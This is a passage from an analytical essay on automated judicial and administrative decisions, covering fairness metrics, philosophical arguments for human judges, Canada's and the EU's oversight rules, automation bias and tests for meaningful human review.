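A lower total number of errors is not always better for the people bound by the decisions. An error that the program repeats across cases is worse when it keeps falling on one group and nobody is looking for it. That supports regular checks by a person or system that is not prone to the same errors. It doesn't by itself support putting a human into every case, which would be an expensive way to find a single recurring problem like the one with receipts.

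### Who decides what accuracy means

In the bail simulations, the same algorithm could have been used to reduce crime or to reduce jailing. However accurate the algorithm is, a court still has to choose between those goals. Someone also has to decide whether a 20% or a 45% risk is enough to keep a person in jail, a choice that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as normative rather than empirical.

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a program can treat them equally by one measure of fairness and unequally by another. For example, say 50 of 100 defendants in group A would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk in each group do reoffend, so the label is equally reliable for both. In group A it labels 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. In group B it labels 20, 4 of them wrongly. It therefore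 wrongly labels 20% of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, but only 5% of the 80 in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, only perfect prediction would equalize both the label's reliability and the error rates, so the program's designer has to choose which inequality to accept.

The choice is easier to miss with a word like "reasonable". Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers favoured the government and companies more than people's answers did, and were closer to the views of white, male, older and more educated respondents. They call these results suggestive and want more research. A later model could easily lose this tilt or acquire another, since its developer can train it to give the answers they think are right. Pruss and Allen similarly argue that working out the ordinary meaning of a legal text still takes discretionary choices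 when judges consult language models.

Volokh would let evaluators choose which qualities to look for, including compassion. For consumer arbitration, he suggested that consumer and business groups agree on the test cases. That is a good model where both sides have organised representatives, but Ben, the defendants in Houston and the tenants with their receipts had no say in choosing the panel. For decisions imposed on people like them, a legislature should set the thresholds and decide which errors matter most, and the court or agency should publish the test cases. A tax office should not define accuracy for its own disputes. If it counted every uncontested assessment as correct, its program would appear most accurate where taxpayers were most easily intimidated.

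The standard will also need to change. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in 2018 (*Can judging be automated?*) that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans, and would not have identified the ruling as wrong decades later. A current model could write a persuasive opinion overruling such a case, but whether it should have the authority to do so is a separate question. Even Volokh accepted that human judges may have to step in when a case calls for new law.

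### Delay, cost and who benefits

Ben's dispute is about 300 euros. A lawyer and a furniture expert would cost more than that, so he will probably pay up or give in, whoever is right. His choice is between a program's judgment and none. Volokh thought that saving money and time might do more than any theory to reconcile the public to AI judges. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now works on an AI decision-maker, used to review complaints that lower courts had overlooked key evidence. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that a machine would make mistakes too, but unlike many judges it would not have more cases than hours in the day.

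The cost of involving a human depends on the task. Reviewing 100,000 claims for twenty minutes each would take about 33,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of twenty judges. If a state could pay for those judges but chooses not to, it can hardly blame the delay on human involvement. A full hearing in every case would take many times as long, and requiring one could keep people like Ben from getting a decision.

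Cheap decisions also help claimants first. Anna can pursue a debt she would otherwise have written off, but so can a company that has bought 50,000 old phone bills and expects most of the debtors not to answer. Lower costs help Ben only if defending a claim becomes as easy as bringing one. A program that asked him about the table, examined his photographs and explained its ruling the same evening would make it that easy. His side would also get more attention than it does under today's payment order.

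## Arguments that a human must decide

According to several philosophers and judges, Ben could fairly complain that no human had decided his case even if a program ruled on his table the same evening and got the facts and the law right. Better technology would not resolve this complaint. Paar (2026), a public law researcher at the University of Graz, finds structural incompatibilities between AI and judging, and concludes that trying to refine the systems until they are "good enough" is bound to fail.

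*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the governments whose AI guidelines call for people to review important automated decisions and have the final say. But Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, complained that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely or justified it clearly.

### Someone who answers for the decision

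Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, starts from a modest idea of the rule of law: laws should be public, clear and stable, and officials should apply the laws they have announced. He thinks this matters mainly because it respects people's ability to step back from their habits and desires, weigh reasons and act on them. His argument about judges follows from that:

1. The law should respect the people it binds as agents who can weigh reasons.
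2. It does so fully only if whoever applies it to them can also weigh reasons, commit to a decision and answer for it.
3. A program cannot commit to a decision in this sense, because it cannot step back and ask whether to follow the law at all.
4. A program's ruling therefore lacks something valuable, even when it is correct.

Tasioulas borrows an example of two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The first questions his patients, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree. The second has learned by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the first treats the patient as a partner. Tasioulas compares the second doctor's training to that of a machine learning system.

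Tasioulas also has separate worries about explanations. An explanation may be secret, too technical, or of the wrong kind, as with a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. It may also be a justification written afterwards that played no part in the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, similarly objects that even a perfect prediction of what a good judge would decide could rest on correlations between patterns of syntax in legal texts. These worries mostly concern learning systems. The argument about answerability applies even to a program whose written rules anyone can follow, so it covers Germany's payment order machines of 1982 as well as current language models.

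Defenders of automation can reply that people already answer for the program, since somebody chose its data, tested it and put it to use. Tasioulas takes this seriously but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. A judge answers to Ben for the ruling against him, while the designers answer to everyone affected, as a group, for a system whose individual results they often did not expect. If Ben asked the head of the court's software department why he got nothing off the price, she could tell him how often the program is right, but she has never considered his table.

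Human judges often fall short of this ideal too. Huq points out that American trial judges reject objections to evidence without giving reasons, as does the Supreme Court when it refuses to hear cases. Tasioulas answers that human courts at least might provide a judge who listens and takes responsibility, so people can reasonably hope for one. But that hope does little for a defendant whose case gets two minutes. A human signature also doesn't guarantee that the person who signed can explain the decision. In Nevada, officials planned a tool to draft rulings on unemployment benefits and cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. The claimant would have a named person to complain about, but after five minutes' work that person may only be able to repeat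 the program's reasons.

Tasioulas does not claim that answerability always outweighs better results, and he expects the balance to vary by setting. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reported that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that a human might make more errors. That preference deserves respect when someone faces prison, but with 300 euros at stake, Ben might reasonably prefer an answer tonight. A human could also take responsibility later, since a judge who hears Ben's objections afresh and reaches her own conclusion answers for it as fully as if she had heard the case first.

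### Judges who could be defendants

Tasioulas also values the fact that officials and citizens live under the same law and reason about it together. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, build a separate argument on a similar idea, which they call role-reversibility:

1. In a democracy, people should face judgment only from those who could face it themselves.
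2. A juror who could be the next defendant has reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and her verdict is part of the community's self-rule.
3. A program cannot stand trial, lose its savings or go to prison.
4. For some decisions, a program should therefore not judge people, however well it would do so.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They argue that this rationale explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, but they don't claim that juries arose because of it. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it has robot defendants. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, adds that a machine cannot experience punishment as a human does, so trying one would achieve little. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez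 (2023) hold that their argument would stand even if machines produced better results in every respect. They apply it only to "certain spheres" of judgment.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges may achieve without it. Tax judges who paid no tax, for example, might stop caring whether the rules were harsh, or might favour others with the same exemption. A program has no income to protect, and a well-tested one might not need role reversal if its purpose is to keep judges from being careless or selfish at other people's expense.

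Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that self-rule is valuable in itself, and that a community governs itself less when it leaves its verdicts to something outside the community, even if the verdicts improve. The reply is coherent, but it also raises doubts about many human judges. A judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and one with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction. If judges need only a theoretical chance of changing places with the people they judge, the ideal is very easy to meet, but if the chance must be realistic, much of the existing judiciary falls short. Juries drawn from the whole population come closest to meeting the stricter standard, particularly in cases about laws that almost anyone might break.

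A community also may not have to govern itself case by case. The legislators who approve a payment order program can fall behind on a bill too, and the program will then treat them as it treats Ben. They accepted that risk when they voted, but they had no particular person in front of them, and seeing the defendant is what might make a juror hesitate. That hesitation is very valuable before a long prison sentence, but less so before an order to pay 900 euros.

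### Mercy

Huq defines mercy as an official's use of discretion to soften a consequence that the law would otherwise rightly impose. A guilty man who requests a shorter sentence because his daughter is dying is asking for mercy. Equity, by contrast, corrects a rule when it produces an injustice that its drafters did not foresee, so the wheelchair user who needs a flat above the rent ceiling can appeal to equity.

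*Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026) describes a lecture in which Brennan-Marquez argued that mercy will be much harder to automate than justice, because it is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it. He and Henderson had earlier called automating mercy impossible even in principle. The argument's premises are that a humane legal system needs mercy and that no rule can settle in advance when to grant it, because people would then be owed it. If a program can only apply what someone has settled in advance, a human must keep the power to depart from the rule.

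Some critics reject the first premise. Gray (2024) describes Dan Markel's view that mercy is unjust because it gives offenders less punishment than they deserve, treats other offenders unequally and overrides democratic decisions. American sentencing gives some support to the worry about inequality. In 2005, the Supreme Court freed federal judges from sentencing guidelines that had bound them. According to Huq, the differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found larger racial disparities. Not all of those departures were merciful, but judges who are free to show leniency can show it to only some offenders.

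The second premise is also doubtful. Tasioulas, who defends a place for mercy in the courts, notes that sentencing guidelines can list an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. A learning system also isn't confined to rules that people have written, so it could recommend leniency in a case nobody had foreseen. It is harder to see how the system could forgive. If mercy means giving up a claim, only someone who holds the claim or represents its holder can show it. The system's recommendation would become mercy when such a person adopted it.

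For the same reason, the argument has little force in Ben's case. The 900 euros belong to Anna, so a judge who let Ben keep them out of pity would be giving away her money. At most, the judge might give him longer to pay. Mercy has a larger role when the state punishes people or collects its own debts, as when the Australian tax office considered waiving Pintarich's interest.

Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for any right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. He is right that a prisoner has no right to a pardon, but a prisoner can still have a right to petition someone who can grant one. If programs without that power made every decision from arrest to release, there would be nobody to petition.

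### The independent and impartial tribunal

Those three arguments are philosophical, but in Europe there is also a legal one, based on the right to an independent and impartial tribunal in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The right applies when someone's civil rights or a criminal charge are at stake, and the tribunal must also be "established by law". Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, gave two reasons for his doubt that a machine can be such a tribunal:

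1. Training and programming dictate a machine's responses, so it can imitate independence but not possess it.
2. A machine has no emotions and cannot show empathy, sympathy or mercy, and people value these qualities in those who judge them.

He raised the best objection to the first reason himself, which is that upbringing, education and surroundings shape human judges too. He answered that people already understand "independent and impartial", when applied to humans, as allowing for such differences. He considered the lack of emotion the crucial difference, though he said he could see both sides of the question.

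The appeal to emotion seems the weaker part of the argument. Article 6 does not mention empathy, and strong feelings can make a judge less impartial. In the same speech, Vos accepted that some people might prefer a machine because it would take the emotion out of a child custody decision.

A more persuasive argument is that a program may not be independent of whoever controls it. In *Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997), a case about a court martial, the European Court of Human Rights assessed independence by considering how members were appointed and for how long, whether they were protected from outside pressure, and whether the body appeared independent. The members were subordinates of the officer who had convened the court martial. A justice ministry that could retrain a program overnight would have more power over it than that officer had over his subordinates, because they could have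 defied him. The same concern arises if a tax authority supplies the program that decides its own disputes, or if a court rents a model from a company that may appear before it.

Because this objection is about institutions, reforms could largely meet it. A state could put the program under the judges' control, allow changes only at fixed intervals, and forbid ministries to interfere with it. The requirement that the tribunal be "established by law" is easier to meet, since a parliament can authorise a program by statute. Vos assumed that some parliaments eventually would. Paar expects the change to be far more drastic, and thinks allowing AI judges would mean rethinking the judiciary's role in a democracy, and with it law itself.

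Vos also worried that if a machine can't be a tribunal, courts might breach Article 6 whenever machine learning informs a judgment, and that the article might need softening. That fear seems exaggerated. A judge who reads a program's summary, like one who reads a clerk's memo, is still the tribunal as long as she makes the decision herself.

### The end of the road

Vos also argues, independently of the wording of Article 6, that judges are the individual's last defence against companies, other citizens and the state, and that nobody above them can correct a final judgment. He would therefore let a program set a pension but not give a final judgment.

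The argument that the last decision-maker must be human is stronger when it is based on power than on finality alone. A government that wants to control a country's final judgments has to win over many judges, some of whom will refuse and say so publicly. If one program gives all the final judgments, whoever controls that program controls every judgment. Finality alone does not justify requiring a human, because every legal system must stop somewhere, and a judge above a program that made no mistakes would have nothing to correct.

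Vos saw a difficulty with his argument. If people can still appeal to a human judge, many will ask why a machine should not make the routine decisions first. He did not resolve this, and even suggested that people with injury claims would find a machine's assessment of their damages more attractive if they could appeal to a human.

The last-resort argument cannot justify putting a human at every stage, but it does set conditions for the appeal. Vos observed, in another context, that appeal courts do not overturn a decision merely because they would have seen the facts differently. If they treated a program's findings the same way, the human judge would accept that Ben's floor is uneven without looking at the photographs. The program would then have decided the only question that matters to him. The appeal therefore has to be a full rehearing. It also has to be affordable, because a fee of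 200 euros would deter most people from pursuing a dispute about 300 euros.

European human rights law makes a similar distinction. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about disciplinary proceedings against doctors, the Strasbourg court accepted in principle that a body that does not meet Article 6 standards may decide first, as long as a court with full jurisdiction can review the decision. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), it required an ordinary criminal court to meet those standards itself, even though the defendant could appeal. Neither case involved a machine, but they suggest by analogy that a state could automate a tax assessment that a court can fully reconsider. The state could not defend an automated trial court on the ground that human judges can hear appeals. The payment order falls in between, because it comes from a court, but if Ben objects in time, his case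 goes to a judge who owes the order no deference.

Vos gave another reason against automating all first decisions. Many cases have more than one right answer, and he feared that the law would stop developing if machines chose between them. Human appeal judges could still develop it, but they would see few new problems if most losers trusted the program and did not appeal. Tasioulas adds that people who no longer make real decisions may lose the skill of judging, and with it the ability to criticise the program. Both concerns support leaving some first-instance cases to humans, but they do not require leaving all of them.

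### Huq's reply: a right to a better machine

Huq starts with a case in which human involvement clearly helped. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the story troubling but thinks it is misleading, because it draws attention to one applicant and away from how human review affects all the others.

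People design, train and test every such system, so he interprets a right to a human decision as a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone. His main objection is that this extra step may do more harm than good, a possibility he calls "undue process". He cites several studies in which probation officers and other professionals overrode statistical predictions of reoffending and made them less accurate.

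Human review can increase the number of errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a program refuses housing to 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. Reviewers correct 40 of the 50 mistakes but also overturn 57 (6%) of the 950 correct refusals, so total errors rise from 50 to 67. In practice, not everyone appeals, and Huq expects wealth, education and class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of a person's case. He calls the undeserving applicants who win "Elizabeth Taylors" and doubts that a reviewer could easily tell them from the wrongly refused Catherines.

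The total counts both kinds of error equally, which many people would dispute. Leaving a family without a home seems worse than housing one that did not quite qualify. Huq replies that the second error can also do harm, because the flat might have gone to someone in greater need, and this reply is strong where flats are scarce.

Huq's objection is even stronger if the program is perfect, because any change a human made to the result would be a mistake. Anyone who still wants a human involved must accept some wrong decisions for the sake of answerability, self-rule or mercy. The real disagreement between Huq and his opponents is over how many wrong decisions these values are worth.

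Huq sees little, if any, value in requiring a human to decide. He argues that a hearing can offend a person's dignity more than a program does, because an official who dislikes you may discuss your failings in public and rank you within minutes. Welfare claimants, who already face stigma, might find a program less humiliating. Where the law lists every relevant fact, nothing else a person tells an official can affect the outcome. In his view, a program's decisions also have reasons, which its designers built in when they chose its aims and data. He suggests that any remaining wish for a human to decide may be little more than "an aesthetic preference".

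The point about humiliation is good, and people who have waited in a benefits office will probably recognise it. The point about built-in reasons is weaker, because those are reasons for having the system, not for refusing Catherine Taylor. Huq also admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer to the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on people's personal participation in legal proceedings, though he doesn't find the claim compelling.

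His alternative is a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. He left the requirements of due process, privacy and equality for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his approach and describes the aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Its main attraction is that one successful claim could improve the system for everyone, including people who would never have complained, while a human who corrects Taylor's file helps only Taylor.

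If this right completely replaced human review, however, Taylor would have no remedy when a well-calibrated system was wrong about her. Huq says that an error alone does not wrong anyone, and compares this to criminal law, where some mistaken convictions are accepted. But convicted people can appeal. Someone bound by a decision they never agreed to can reasonably ask for a way to have errors in their own case corrected, even if the system works well overall. Taylor would also struggle to use the new right, because she would need data from thousands of other cases to prove that the system was badly calibrated. A regulator or an association could get that data more easily. The two rights are compatible, so a legislature could adopt both.

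Huq's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He was writing about high-volume decisions with enough past data to make predictions, such as welfare, bail and hiring. He thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative element, which excludes much of what civil and criminal courts do and probably also whether Ben's table was good enough. But he was assessing the technology of 2020, and current models handle questions of legal judgment far better, so a defender of automation can extend his reasoning to Ben's dispute. The evidence about overrides is harder to extend because it comes mostly from predictions of reoffending. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to inferring from people's bad decisions that machines would decide better. They think this inference leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations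 involved in decisions about people.

### Whether people see machine judges as fair

Some of these claims seem testable by experiment. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings led by either a human or an AI judge. The proceedings also varied in whether the litigant got a hearing and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants generally rated the human-led proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision. In some circumstances, they considered AI-led proceedings no less fair than human-led ones.

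The participants' main reasons were that they thought human judges were more accurate and considered the case more thoroughly. Whether litigants could voice their opinions and whether the judge understood their perspective mattered less. If that is right, much of the public's reluctance may fade once people believe that the machines are accurate, and Tasioulas's argument does not describe most people's reasons. Dhami's offenders, who wanted a human despite the extra errors, seem closer to his view. They had stood before a judge, although her report is an observation and not a controlled comparison.

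Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested intermediate arrangements in an online experiment. Participants read short descriptions of decisions about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. A human decided in one version and an algorithm in another. In two others, a human decided with an algorithm's help, either using it as one source of information or following it most of the time. Participants gave the highest fairness ratings to the human who used the algorithm as a source and the lowest to the algorithm alone. Beliefs about accuracy again explained part of the difference. Participants rated a human with a machine's help above a human alone, so they evidently did not want to keep machines out.

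The stage at which AI is used also seems to matter. The National Center for State Courts (2023), an American organisation that supports state courts, reported that AI can make proceedings seem fairer when it handles only the initial search for information. This may be because people expect judges who search alone to look for material that supports an opinion they have already formed.

All of this concerns perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision as fair and feel they should accept it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note research finding that perceptions of fair procedure influence compliance with the law. This gives courts a practical reason to care about those perceptions, although Huq mentions that other researchers have challenged the evidence. Actual legitimacy is whether the court has the right to bind people in this way. A program could earn excellent ratings with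 a friendly tone and a clear explanation while ignoring Ben's photographs, and a fair procedure can be unpopular, especially with the people who lose.

Perceptions also change. Vos remembers a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras. The public did accept them, but that does not show that the cameras were legitimate from the start or that the early objections were mistaken. Even if people one day prefer machine judges, that preference will not make role reversal any easier for a machine. Low ratings today do not prove that a human must decide, but they are a good reason for courts to offer hearings and understandable decisions, whether a human or a machine decides.

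### Where the human has to be

Of these arguments, only role reversal clearly requires a human to decide every case before the decision takes effect. Reviewing only the verdicts that defendants contest would not be enough, because a juror who did so would not have judged the other defendants. But the argument is convincing mainly for serious criminal charges, which are a small share of the decisions that bind people.

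Tasioulas's argument, in its strict form, also calls for a human judge in each case, because he values having a person decide and answer for the result. But he accepts that other benefits can outweigh this. For routine debts and assessments, it seems enough that anyone who wants an answerable judge can have one decide the matter afresh. Article 6 leads to a similar division. On Vos's reading, a human must decide every dispute that comes to trial, but an authority may issue a tax assessment automatically if a court can later reconsider it in full.

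The arguments from mercy and last resort require a human only at some point in the process. The argument from mercy requires someone who has the power to spare people and whom they can reach. A prisoner who does not know he can ask for mercy may need an official to review his case unprompted. The last-resort argument requires a human judge to be available at the end, with the authority to reconsider the facts as well as the law.

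None of this requires a human to check Anna's payment order if Ben received it, understood it and chose not to object. But Ben's right to object does not protect his partner, who cannot oppose the order. If a program also decides whose money is in the shared account, the partner needs a separate way to reach a human judge.

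## A human in every case, and when approval becomes a formality

Under mandatory involvement, a human must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The rule is attractive because nobody has to spot an error, understand a letter or meet a deadline to get a human's attention. Ben's partner, for example, would not have to look for a judge. Legislators also like the rule because it seems to combine a program's speed with an official's judgment. But officials can take part in a decision in very different ways, some of which add almost nothing.

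### Deciding, signing and stopping

If the law required a court officer to take part in Anna's claim, the officer might decide it herself with a program's advice. She would read Anna's form, see the program's estimate that the claim is well founded, and write the order or refuse it. Judges who look at a risk score before a bail hearing work this way. Or the program might draft the order and the officer approve it, as the human arbitrator does in the AAA's service. Or the finished order might appear on her screen and go out after an hour unless she stops it.

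These arrangements differ most when the officer is busy. If she has to decide, no order goes out until she does. If she only has to sign, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means writing a new order and perhaps explaining it to a superior. If she only has the power to stop an order, the program's answer takes effect even when she is away. A power to stop orders amounts to mandatory involvement only if she must open every file, because otherwise nobody can tell an order she accepted from one she never saw.

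### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires a human decision-maker only where the stakes are high. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four levels by their likely impact. At Levels I and II, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. A human must make the final decision at Level III, where the effects can be hard to reverse, and at Level IV, where they are often irreversible.

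The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire that a department uses to find its system's level. Sixty-five questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and a system that scores more than half of those points reaches Level III. Another 41 questions cover precautions such as consultation, data quality and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can take 15% off the system's risk score.

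This deduction can remove the human from the decision. Suppose a system for disability benefits scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in Level II, where it may decide alone. Better data should make wrong refusals rarer, but wide consultation doesn't catch the ones that remain. The guide also tells departments that don't know the right answer to a question to pick the lowest-scoring one, so an unknown risk gets the lowest score.

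The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments that kept the requirement for a human decision at the two upper levels. It also proposed that departments record every time a human overrides a system and use those records to correct the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The guide to the questionnaire, last updated in May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

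### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a human to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A recital says that final decisions in the courts must remain human, but recitals guide interpretation and create no duty of their own.

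Many systems that courts, employers and lenders use are high-risk. The machines that issue German payment orders would probably fall outside the Act, because they apply rules that people wrote and infer nothing.

Article 14 does not apply to these systems yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, and Article 14 is in Section 2.

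### Forty-one policies and their shared assumption

All such rules assume that the human can do the job. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines the word precisely. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that mention research usually cite its warnings.

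Green's case against them runs as follows:

1. Governments justify using a risky algorithm by promising that a human will correct it.
2. People cannot reliably correct algorithms.
3. The promise therefore leaves the risk in place while it reassures legislators and the public.
4. Without that reassurance, governments would have to improve the algorithm or give it up.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew the tool had flaws and relied on judges' discretion to contain them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green finds this circular, since a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence and needs to be reliable if it is. He is right about reliability,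 but the charge of circularity seems less fair, because a court can find that a score made no difference in one case without ruling that it must never make one.

The fourth premise is the least certain. Green expects more scrutiny of algorithms once nobody can point to a human in the process, but German legislators introduced automated payment orders knowing that no one would check the claims. If a government would have used the program anyway, even a weak check may be better than none.

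### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

Most of the evidence for the second premise concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. This bias can lead officials to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice even though the file contradicts it. According to the research Green reviews, it affects experts too, and persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

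American judges, by contrast, often trust risk scores too little. They regularly depart from them, but in several places they did so mostly to detain people whose scores favored release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Too much trust and too little can exist together, since in both cases people struggle to tell which of a program's outputs are wrong.

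A program can influence a decision even when the official does not follow it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors. An official who sees a score may think less about the defendant's job or children.

In experiments, the obvious remedy of explaining the output did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at spotting its mistakes.

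Some people can oversee algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff use a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and an evaluation found that the staff overrode many of its errors. Some bail judges also improved on their algorithm, although the randomised trial found no clear gain on average. The average reviewer seems to add little, and laws that require human review will usually be carried out by average reviewers.

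How well human review works also depends on what the human has to check. Most of these studies concern predictions, which a reviewer cannot verify because the event has not happened yet. Green rightly says that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. But an official can check a program's salary figure against a payslip, and a judge can look up a case that a draft cites. Review should work better wherever the reviewer has a source that does not depend on the program.

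Progress in AI both helps and hinders human review. A current model makes fewer mistakes than the old scoring tools and gives its reasons, so a careful reader has more to test. But in the experiments, fluent explanations like these made people too trusting. If one draft in 200 is wrong and an officer approves 40 a day, she meets one error a week. To catch it, she has to read all 200 drafts with equal suspicion, and she will soon have good reason to think the effort is wasted.

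### Recruiters, and a judge with 1,000 decisions

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), how they used automated tools in high-volume recruitment, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice these employers were using the tools to make decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

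One of its case studies describes a tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but she looks at the green candidates first, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button herself. Her attention goes mostly to the applicants who least need protection. In the EU's travel authorisation system, by contrast, officials decide the applications that the program has not approved.

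Workload, rather than laziness, may explain what the managers did. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The ICO found that employers use such tools to work more efficiently and hire faster for jobs that attract many applicants.

A rejected applicant loses no legal right, so these are not binding decisions. The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so its finding is not evidence of how common the practice is, but it does make organisations' accounts of their own checking hard to rely on. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. It also infers that full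 automation is rare in the UK because many systems keep a human involved, but the recruiters would have said that about their own systems too.

Vos expects courts to come under similar pressure. If a judge receives 1,000 decisions from a machine, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval", he said in his Sydney lecture, reported in Legal Futures' *Vos*. He added that AI can produce its advice much faster than a judge can check it. "Inevitably" goes too far, because a state could pay for the checking. At twenty minutes a file, 1,000 files would take one judge about two months. But a court that adopted the program to save those two months will be reluctant to spend them on review. The English judiciary requires the responsible judge to verify every AI output, which is manageable while judges mainly use AI for research but would be very hard with 1,000 draft judgments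 waiting.

### Blame without control

A human who cannot realistically correct a program can still be blamed for its errors. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green points out that the chief himself had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

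The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This suits the institution, which can take credit for the machine's precision and blame a person for the machine's errors. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion.

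It is fair to blame people for errors to the extent that they had control over them. The Quebec arbitrator who cited invented cases had chosen to use an AI tool, and he had every opportunity to look the cases up. A clerk who must approve 400 payment orders an hour has nine seconds for each and no control over the number. If an order is wrong, the court's management is more to blame than the clerk.

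Ben may also lose legal protections. EU and UK data protection law provides special safeguards, such as the right to contest the outcome, for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the court treats the clerk's nine seconds as meaningful involvement, it can claim that these safeguards do not apply to Ben's order. The ICO saw this happen with the recruiters, who had not set up the required safeguards because they did not think they were automating decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. Nominal human involvement can therefore leave someone worse off than an openly automated decision would.

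### Making the check real

Regulators have responded with tests for whether human involvement is meaningful. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) asks whether the person has the power to change the result, the training to question it, and the necessary information, resources and time. It also asks about independence, because an organisation that has invested heavily in a system may discourage staff from disputing its results. The Dutch regulator expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

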